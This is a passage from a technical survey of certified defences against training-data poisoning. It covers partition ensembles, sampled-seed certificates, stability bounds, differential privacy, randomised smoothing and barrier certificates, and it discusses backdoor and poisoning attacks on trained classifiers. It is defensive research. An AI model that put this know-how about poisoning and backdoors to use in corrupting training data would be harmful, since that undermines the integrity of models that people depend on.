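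Deletion is equally simple, because removing a record from storage gives exactly the classifier that would have been built without it. The drawback is accuracy, because distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what an image shows. The developer therefore needs good features, and these must come from data that the attacker cannot change.

Decision trees show that a deterministic learner can still be unstable. A standard tree-building program picks the question that best separates the classes, uses it to split the data, and repeats this in each part. Suppose the best first question misclassifies 10 of 1,000 samples and the second best misclassifies 11. Relabelling one sample that only the second question gets wrong reverses their order, and the whole tree below may change. The same jump between candidates occurs when a developer tunes a learning rate.

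*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) presents a tool that builds a tree on a symbolic description of all possible poisoned datasets and keeps every split that could be chosen on at least one of them. The certifier needs no assumption about seeds, but it still over-approximates the set of possible results. A random forest would depend on the seed, because it draws random samples and features for each tree.

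### One model per shard

The counting argument also works for neural networks if each training sample can affect only one vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k disjoint shards, trains one network on each and returns the class with the most votes. A hash function assigns each sample to a shard. For images, the hash is the sum of the pixel values modulo k.

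Inserting or deleting one sample changes only one shard, so ρ such changes affect at most ρ votes. In the worst case, every affected model switches from the winning class c to the same rival c′, which reduces the gap by 2ρ. If ties go to the class with the lower number, the ensemble's prediction is stable for up to

ρ = (votes for c − votes for c′ − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if c′ has the lower number and 0 otherwise. The rival that gives the smallest ρ determines the certificate. If 1,600 of 3,000 models vote for the digit 7 and 900 for the digit 1, the prediction is stable against 349 insertions or deletions. Replacing an image counts as one of each, because the new image may belong to another shard, so this allows for 174 replacements.

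The theorem assumes that each model is a deterministic function of its shard, treated as an unordered set. To ensure this, Levine and Feizi sort each shard by pixel values before training and use the shard's number as the random seed. Sorting undoes any reordering of the dataset by an attacker, but malicious code that picks the batches during training would still be a threat. The hash that assigns each sample to a shard depends only on that sample, so deleting one record can't move others to a different shard.

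They also fixed a flaw in the published training program that they adapted. The program normalised images with values computed from the whole training set, so one poisoned image could have influenced every model. They computed these values separately for each shard instead.

The ensemble also fixes its run settings, but this assumption is much less restrictive than in Abstract Gradient Training. Repeating the run on a shard whose data has not changed yields the same model. The certificate treats the model from any changed shard as controlled by the attacker, so it does not matter how far that model moves, in which order it sees the data or from which initialisation it starts. The method does not need to propagate bounds through the training steps, so developers can use deep networks and train them for as long as they like.

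The benefit is clearest for deletion requests. The developer keeps the stored models for all untouched shards and can retrain the others with any seed, hardware or hyperparameters. Certified predictions stay the same as long as the deletions remain within ρ. This guarantee does not hold if the developer retrains every shard with new seeds, because all the votes may then change, or tunes hyperparameters on the whole dataset, because one record could then affect every shard. Levine and Feizi took most of their settings from earlier publications.

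They also compared ensembles in which all models share one seed with ensembles that use a different seed for each shard. On MNIST, the number of changes certified for half the test images differed by at most about 3%. Distinct seeds usually made the ensemble more accurate, by up to 2.3 percentage points, probably because the models shared fewer mistakes. The certificates of individual images may have varied more than these medians.

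The drawback is that each model sees very little data. The table gives some results for insertions and deletions, and for a variant that handles flipped labels. The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset and attack | Shards | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the ensemble | Changes certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
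| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| MNIST, flipped labels | 3,000 | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, flipped labels | 1,000 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |

With 3,000 shards, each MNIST model trains on about 20 images. On CIFAR-10, even 50 shards reduce accuracy to 70%, compared with about 90% for ordinary small networks.

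The label-flipping variant does much better because the images can be trusted. All models share a feature extractor trained on the whole set of images without labels, and each model is then trained on only the labels in its own shard. In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi gave each shard a single label for the task of telling 1s from 7s, and grouped the images by clustering. The ensemble classified 95.5% of test images correctly, and flipping up to 5,952 of the 13,007 labels could not change any of these predictions.

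### The comparison on MNIST

Sosnin and colleagues compared Abstract Gradient Training with the label-flipping ensemble of 3,000 models. The ensemble gave stronger guarantees in every case tested. They put its total training time at about 20 hours, or 0.4 minutes per model, against a few seconds for their own method. The ensemble also takes 3,000 times as much memory as one model of the same size, and it has to run all 3,000 models for every prediction.

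The figure of 20 hours is probably too high. Levine and Feizi report 0.16 minutes per model for this variant, or 8 hours in total, not counting the shared feature extractor. Even the version for insertions and deletions, at 0.27 minutes per model, would take 13.5 hours, and many models can train in parallel. Both variants still require far more computation than the method of Sosnin and colleagues, which needed three training steps of 1.6 seconds each.

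The comparison does not isolate the effect of fixing the run. Sosnin and colleagues copied the ensemble's curve from the original paper, which used larger models. Their own run used full batches, so fixing the data order made no difference. Their weaker guarantees come mainly from loose interval bounds. The two methods also have different purposes, since Abstract Gradient Training analyses a model that a developer already wants to use, while the ensemble replaces it.

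Sosnin and colleagues write that partition methods cannot reason about backdoors, whereas *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) counts backdoors among the attacks these methods stop, provided that the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. Both positions are defensible. The vote count can prove that poisoning did not change the answer for an image with a given trigger, but it does not prove that the answer is right or cover every trigger the attacker might use, which certifiers based on parameter bounds can attempt.

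### Later ensembles and hybrids

The basic vote count treats every changed sample as a lost vote for the winning class. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines this by cutting the data into smaller parts and giving each part to several models. A poisoned sample then affects a fixed group of models, some of which may already have voted for the rival class. Since the attacker can't choose the members of a group freely, the worst case is often less damaging.

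There may be little left to gain beyond such refinements. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs m clean samples to classify an input correctly, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/m poisoned samples among N, which is about the number of shards that could each support a good model. If the conjecture is true, both kinds of partition ensemble are optimal up to a constant factor, provided they use the most data-efficient learner. The conjecture doesn't rule out large gains from better learners.

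Certifying a whole test set together also improves on certifying each input separately. Suppose an attacker can make five changes, enough to flip either of two predictions but not both, because each requires altering different shards. Separate certificates count both predictions as lost. *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, a student thesis by Ooi at Imperial College London, uses a mixed-integer program to find the worst single attack on a batch of test inputs. For the basic ensemble, this method certified up to 14% more test samples than separate certificates did.

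Ooi also explored using Abstract Gradient Training inside the ensemble, a combination that Sosnin and colleagues had left to future work. With it, the certificate need not assume that any change to a shard switches its model's vote. In the vote of 1,600 to 900, an attacker needs to switch 350 models. If every model's vote were certified against one change in its shard, each switch would take at least two changes, and the whole attack at least 700.

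This combination brings back the assumptions that the plain ensemble avoids. A touched shard now keeps its vote only if it retrains with the original order, initialisation and hyperparameters. Sorting also means that a replaced image may take a different place in the list and shift its neighbours into other batches. Full batches would solve this, and they need little compute for small shards.

However, interval bounds work poorly with small shards, because one changed image among 20 is 5% of the batch. Larger shards would make the individual certificates stronger but leave fewer votes. Ooi presents the hybrid as a research direction and proposes a mixed ensemble to balance accuracy against robustness.

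## Guarantees that hold over random training runs

A proof about one training run is of little use to developers who need an ordinary neural network and expect to retrain it with new seeds, and a proof about every run is usually infeasible. A guarantee over random runs is a middle option. Several methods offer one, but they differ in what they randomise and in whether the attacker may know the random values.

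### Certifying a sample of seeds

The cheapest method needs no new certifier. The developer draws seeds at random, runs a fixed-run certifier once for each seed and counts how often it proves the property P. Suppose the certifier would succeed for fewer than 95% of all seeds. The probability of 59 successes in 59 runs would then be below

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485.

If a developer does 59 runs and all succeed, they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of seeds lead to certification. They can allow a few failures if they decide in advance how many to tolerate and do more runs. The table gives the number of runs needed for 95% confidence.

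| Share of seeds that certify | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The computing time is modest for small models. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues, 2024) reports that one training run of a film-review classifier takes 55 seconds with bounds and 25 seconds without. At that speed, 59 certified runs take 54 minutes.

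Each success is a proof for every dataset in T(D), so the guarantee holds even if the attacker learns the seed before choosing how to poison the data. At most 5% of seeds are uncertified, and a random draw will probably avoid them. The guarantee fails if the attacker picks the seed, because up to 215 million of the about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds are uncertified, and any of those could break P. It also fails if the developer trains with 100 seeds and keeps the most accurate model, because that seed is no longer a random draw.

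P has to mean the same thing for every seed. In the four-sample example, 20 orders keep their own prediction despite the label change, but only 8 of those give class 1. A developer who needs class 1 can therefore count only those 8 as successes.

One set of runs can serve any number of test inputs, since the certifier checks inputs after training. To have 95% confidence in the results for all 10,000 inputs together, the developer needs 238 runs, and an input counts as certified only if none of them fails on it. Up to 5% of seeds may still be bad for each certified input, and the bad seeds may differ between inputs, so a newly trained model could break the property on about 5% of the certified inputs. That is no better than the disagreement between ordinary CIFAR-10 runs, so a developer who cares about the whole test set needs to certify that the property holds for well over 95% of seeds.

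A sampled guarantee can also cover retraining with a new seed after a deletion request, which a fixed-run certificate does not. Shuffling N − 1 records gives the same distribution of orders as shuffling N records, dropping one and moving the later ones up. If the certifier's bounds allow for this shift, as the replacement rule does when training clips gradients, the sampled guarantee covers retraining on the remaining records with a fresh shuffle.

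### Algorithmic stability

Learning theorists also compare training runs on slightly different datasets, usually to explain why models do well on new data. A training method is uniformly stable with constant s if replacing one training sample changes the trained model's average loss on any test sample by at most s, where the average is over the random draws made during training.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, show that stochastic gradient descent is stable in this sense when it takes few steps. For a convex loss, the bound, which *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) restates, is

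s ≤ (2L²/N) · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T),

where L is the greatest possible length of a sample's gradient, N is the number of samples and αₜ is the learning rate at step t. It requires that the gradient change smoothly and that the learning rate not be too high. With L = 1, 10,000 samples and 10,000 steps at a rate of 0.1, s is at most 0.2.

The proof trains on both datasets side by side, with the same initial parameters and the same random sequence of sample positions. Both runs start at the same point, so the distance between them is zero. Each step then draws one of the N positions:

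- With probability 1 − 1/N, both runs get the same sample. On a convex loss, a gradient step of suitable size never moves two points further apart, so the distance does not grow.
- With probability 1/N, the runs get different samples. Each gradient has length at most L, so the distance grows by at most 2αₜL.

The distance therefore grows by at most 2αₜL/N per step on average. Adding up these increases bounds the final distance, and multiplying that bound by L gives a bound on the loss.

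Both this proof and Abstract Gradient Training compare runs with the same data order and initialisation, but their conclusions differ. The proof bounds the gap between the average loss after training on D and the average loss after training on D′. Pairing runs that share a seed makes the gap easier to bound, but the gap is the same if the actual runs use unrelated seeds. The Abstract Gradient Training certificate covers only pairs of runs that share a seed.

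In exchange, stability bounds only an average over training runs. If changing a sample flips a prediction in 1% of runs, the average error on that input moves by only one percentage point, but a model deployed from one of those runs still makes the flipped prediction. The bound also assumes that the attacker fixes the dataset before the random draw and so cannot target whichever sample comes last.

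For convex losses, the same argument yields a stronger result if training shuffles the data and visits every sample once per pass. A changed sample then appears exactly once in each pass, whatever the order. If n samples change, batches hold b samples and training makes E passes at rate α, the two parameter vectors end at most

2αLnE/b

apart. This holds for every shuffle and every initialisation, as long as the two runs share them. For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, with ten replaced samples, batches of 100, a rate of 0.1 and ten passes, the distance is at most 0.2. The developer can train with any seed and then treat every prediction with a margin above 0.2 as stable for that run, without propagating any bounds.

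In the four-sample example, changing a label by 0.2 changes one gradient by 0.2, so at a learning rate of 0.5 it moves θ by at most 0.1. This is the exact worst case over all 24 orders. Plain interval arithmetic gave 0.3375 for a single changed label in one order.

The training loss of a neural network is not convex, so a gradient step can push two runs apart. Hardt and colleagues also derive a bound for this case, where the random order matters more. The paired runs are identical until the changed sample first comes up, which usually takes a while in a random order. If the learning rate falls during training, the steps are small by then, which limits how far the runs can separate. An attacker who can make the changed sample come up early removes this advantage.

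### Differential privacy as a defence against poisoning

Private training adds randomness on purpose. Many methods use a slightly weaker form of the differential privacy described earlier, with a small allowance δ. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results, an (ε, δ)-differentially private training method M satisfies

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ.

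The standard method, DP-SGD, clips each sample's gradient, picks batches at random and adds random noise to every update. The noise provides the privacy, so the guarantee still holds with a fixed, public initialisation, provided the initialisation does not depend on the data.

To turn this into a poisoning certificate, take δ = 0 and apply the definition r times, changing one record each time. The probability of any result then changes by a factor of at most e^(rε). This is called group privacy. Suppose that a randomly trained model gives a test input its most likely class with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂. After r changes, the first probability is at least e^(−rε)p₁ and the second is at most e^(rε)p₂. The most likely class therefore stays the same if

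r < ln(p₁/p₂) / (2ε).

With p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the prediction tolerates 14 changed records. At ε = 1, it tolerates one.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, built certificates for individual predictions in this way. They trained 1,000 private networks on each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 500 on CIFAR-10, where each network saw 10,000 images. The networks vote on each test image, and the votes give confidence limits for p₁ and p₂. A search then finds the largest r for which the top class is safe. Liu and colleagues use Rényi differential privacy, a variant that more tightly tracks the privacy loss over many training steps.

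On Fashion-MNIST, 52.21% of test images were correctly classified and certified against 80 insertions or deletions, compared with at most 27.23% for the earlier methods tested. More noise gave larger certified sizes but lower accuracy on clean data. Ordinary networks exceed 90% accuracy on this dataset, so the protection sacrifices substantial accuracy. It also requires training 1,000 networks, which takes a lot of compute.

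Part of the improvement comes from a new group-privacy formula, which is open to doubt. If each step includes any given sample with probability q, it includes at least one of r changed samples with probability 1 − (1 − q)^r. Liu and colleagues put this larger probability into the formula for a single changed sample. With batches of 128 from 60,000 images and r = 80, the probability is about 16%. But a batch may contain several changed samples, whose clipped gradients add up, and the published proof sketch gives the noisy update the same mean however many the batch contains.

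With full batches (q = 1), the formula gives the same privacy loss for 80 changed samples as for one, although 80 gradients can shift the sum 80 times as far. At the settings above, only about 1.3% of batches would contain more than one changed sample, so the effect on the results may be small. But the certified sizes are sound only if the complete proof accounts for those batches.

The certificate applies to the class that would win a vote among infinitely many random runs. Since that winner depends only on the dataset, the guarantee covers every dataset within r changes simultaneously. A real vote has 1,000 networks, which adds two risks. The confidence limits may be wrong, with a probability of 0.001 per prediction, or up to ten expected errors in 10,000 predictions. A close vote among 1,000 networks trained on poisoned data can also, by chance, pick a class other than the certified one.

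The guarantee holds only if the attacker does not know the noise in advance. If the developer publishes the seeds, the 1,000 networks become a fixed function of the data, and the attacker can search for records that exploit those particular draws. Under a fixed-run certificate, by contrast, the attacker may know the seed, but the developer must reuse it.

### Adding noise to predictions

Differential privacy can also protect the answers of a model that only its developer can inspect. In private prediction, the developer trains the model normally and adds noise to each answer before releasing it. A yes-or-no answer, coded as 1 or 0, can change by at most 1, so Laplace noise with scale 1/ε is always enough. This is often more noise than needed, because for many inputs no single record could change the answer.

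A developer can't simply add less noise to stable answers, since the amount of noise could itself reveal something about the data. The usual solution is smooth sensitivity, which makes the noise level change gradually from one dataset to the next. Wicker and colleagues compute an upper bound on it with Abstract Gradient Training. If the certifier proves that up to k changes to the data leave a prediction unchanged, the smooth sensitivity S is at most

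e^(−βk), with β = ε / (2 · ln(2/δ)),

and Laplace noise with scale 2S/ε gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, β is about 0.041. A prediction certified for 50 changes then needs noise of scale 0.26 instead of 1. The factor of 2 means that certificates for fewer than 17 changes do not help at this setting. (Wicker and colleagues print the decay as e^(−2βk). A later restatement by Ghitu and Wicker has e^(−βk), the more cautious form, which these figures use.)

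Wicker and colleagues certified some film-review predictions for up to 50 changes. On retinal scans, noise based on smooth sensitivity kept accuracy high at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the standard noise allowed. However, every answer uses up some privacy; by simple addition, 100 answers at ε = 1 have a total privacy loss of 100.

The proof assumes an initialisation and data order that are "arbitrary, but fixed". This is less of a restriction for privacy than for unlearning. If the developer always trains with settings r₀, the noisy answer is a random function of the dataset alone, and the guarantee holds even if r₀ is public. But the noise level is specific to that run, and reusing it with another seed could leak data because the new model may be less stable on the same input.

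A developer who wants random seeds can draw one, compute the sensitivity for that run and add noise to match. Write M_r for the noisy answer with seed r. If every M_r is private, then

average of Pr[M_r(D) is in S] ≤ average of (e^ε · Pr[M_r(D′) is in S] + δ),

where both averages are over r. The right-hand side is e^ε times the average probability on D′, plus δ, so the randomly seeded procedure is private too. This step works only if the seeds have the same distribution for D and D′. Picking the seed that gives the best accuracy or the tightest certificate makes the choice depend on the data and adds a privacy cost, as tuning does.

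The inequality also has to hold for every possible seed. If it fails for a share γ of seeds, γ adds to δ. Checking 59 seeds without a failure would still leave a possible γ of 5%, while δ should be far below one divided by the number of records. Reducing γ to 10⁻⁵ by sampling would take about 300,000 certified runs without a failure, so recomputing the sensitivity for each seed is far better.

The data order needs more care than the initialisation, because adding or removing a record can move others between batches. Wicker and colleagues suggest taking the largest and smallest gradient bounds over the whole dataset instead of over each batch, which gives a loose bound that does not depend on the order.

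*Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to numerical predictions and to releasing the model itself. To release the model, Ghitu and Wicker train from a random initialisation, bound the smooth sensitivity of the parameters and add noise to their final values. Each certified run takes about four times as much compute as normal training, and they need fewer than ten runs with different budgets, so the total can reach about 36 times that of normal training.

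They also use randomness in the choice of records. If training uses a secret random subset containing a share q of the records, a guarantee of ε for the subset becomes

ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

for the full dataset. A tenth of the records and ε = 1 give about 0.16. The improvement arises because any one person's record probably plays no part in training. A random initialisation brings no such gain in these proofs, since every record still takes part.

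Group privacy could in principle also give their released models poisoning certificates, but the values of ε are often too high. With δ = 0, classifiers for five MNIST digits matched non-private accuracy only at ε = 15. Certifying a prediction against a single changed record would then require p₁ to be more than e³⁰ (about ten trillion) times p₂. Film review classifiers matched non-private accuracy at ε = 5, which still requires a ratio above e¹⁰ (about 22,000).

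### Noise in the training data and random subsets

Randomised smoothing puts the randomness into the training data. The developer makes many noisy copies of the dataset, trains a model on each and returns the class with the most votes. *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025) lists versions for different attacks. Rosenfeld and colleagues certify against changed labels, RAB against backdoor patterns added to training and test inputs, and BagFlip against joint changes to features and labels.

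Labels give the simplest case. Suppose there are two classes and each label flips with probability 0.4 before training. If an attacker changes one label, the probability of any noisy dataset changes by a factor of at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. This is differential privacy for labels with ε = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, so the group privacy formula applies. A prediction with p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01 is certified against five changed labels. More careful calculations can certify against more changes, but 40% of the labels the models learn from are still wrong.

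For changed inputs, the noise is usually Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the top class wins with probability at least p, the vote is safe against any change to the training inputs whose total length is below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The total length combines all changed samples. If 100 samples change by equal amounts, each may change by only a tenth of the limit.

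The number of models restricts what the developer can prove. Even if 1,000 models all agree, p is known with 99.9% confidence only to be above 0.9931, so the limit cannot exceed 2.46σ. If 10,000 models all agreed, this maximum would rise to 3.20σ, a small gain for ten times as much training.

Because these proofs compare only the noisy datasets and treat everything afterwards as a computation on them, they apply to any training program whose initialisation and data order don't depend on the data, including the deep networks that RAB certifies. The developer can fix the initialisation and data order for all models or draw new ones for each. If they are fixed, the certificate covers the vote over data noise for those settings, and other settings may produce a different winner. If they are drawn anew, the vote also averages over seeds, and the developer can retrain with new seeds. In both cases,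 the attacker must not know the noise.

Smoothing with noise covers altered records but not insertions or deletions. Bagging covers both by training each model on a random subset. Suppose each subset consists of 100 draws from 60,000 samples, with replacement, and an attacker replaces 100 of the samples. A subset misses all of the replaced samples with probability

(1 − 100/60,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.85.

Each subset of the clean data can be paired with the subset of the poisoned data that has the same positions. Training one model on each, with the same seed, gives two identical models in about 85% of pairs. The poisoning can therefore lower p₁ by at most 0.154 and raise p₂ by at most 0.154, so the top class is safe if its lead exceeds 0.31. As in the stability proof, the shared seed is used only to compare two averages, and the developer never has to reuse it. Partition ensembles also rely on changed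 records reaching only some of the models, but their fixed shards make the guarantee certain instead of probable.

### Barrier certificates

Taheri and colleagues propose a certificate that at first sight seems to cover every run. They treat training as a system that moves through the space of parameters, and call a parameter vector unsafe if it lowers test accuracy by more than a chosen amount. A barrier certificate is a function B of the parameters with three properties:

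- B is zero or negative at every permitted starting point.
- B is positive at every unsafe point.
- If B is zero or negative before a training step, it is still zero or negative after that step, for all permitted poisoned data.

If all three hold, training cannot reach an unsafe point. The proof is by induction over the steps, as in Abstract Gradient Training, but the safe region can have any shape, not only a box. The guarantee would cover every starting point in the set, and every data order if the step property holds for every batch.

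Nobody knows how to find such a function exactly for a real network, so Taheri and colleagues train a second neural network to serve as B. They generate examples for B by drawing a random initialisation and a poisoning strength, altering the first network's training data with a known attack, and training that network to the end. The attacks are projected gradient descent, a backdoor attack and Bullseye Polytope. They then use fresh runs of the same kind to test whether B has the required properties.

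The number of test cases comes from the same formula as the 59 seeds. To be confident at level 1 − η that at most a share v of cases violate the conditions, one needs at least

ln η / ln(1 − v)

cases without a violation. The MNIST experiment used 1,800 cases and a confidence of 99.99%, which gives v ≈ 0.5%.

However, when a developer samples seeds for a fixed-run certifier, every success proves the property for all permitted datasets, whereas each case here contains a single poisoned dataset produced by one of the chosen attacks. The main theorem is stated for all perturbations within the certified size, but its proof covers all except a share v of the scenarios that the sampling procedure would generate. A dataset that this procedure never produces can be harmful without affecting the bound.

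Suppose an attacker can flip one of 1,000 labels, and exactly one flip breaks the model. A test of 59 randomly chosen flips would miss it with probability 94%. The resulting conclusion that at least 95% of flips are harmless would be correct, but it would give no protection against an attacker who searches for the harmful one.

The induction also has a gap, because the sampled parameter vectors come from the beginning and end of each run, but the third property must hold at every step in between. A violation rate of 0.5% among the sampled vectors does not limit the failure rate of a run with thousands of steps. Counting outcomes directly would be simpler and safer. If 1,800 fresh runs all kept their accuracy within the limit, the developer could claim with 99.99% confidence that at least 99.5% of runs under the same attacks and random initialisations would do so.

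The certified perturbation sizes reflect the weaker guarantee. On MNIST, with every training image altered, Taheri and colleagues certify 90% accuracy for changes of up to 0.13 per pixel, close to the 0.14 at which their sampled attacks began to succeed. FullCert covers every possible alteration, but only for one run, and when distinguishing 1s from 7s it certified changes of just 0.0001 per pixel. In a comparison using backdoor attacks on MNIST, the barrier method certified 80% accuracy up to 0.15 and RAB up to 0.10. RAB's figure covers every perturbation within its limit, so the barrier method's larger figure is not a stronger version of the same guarantee.
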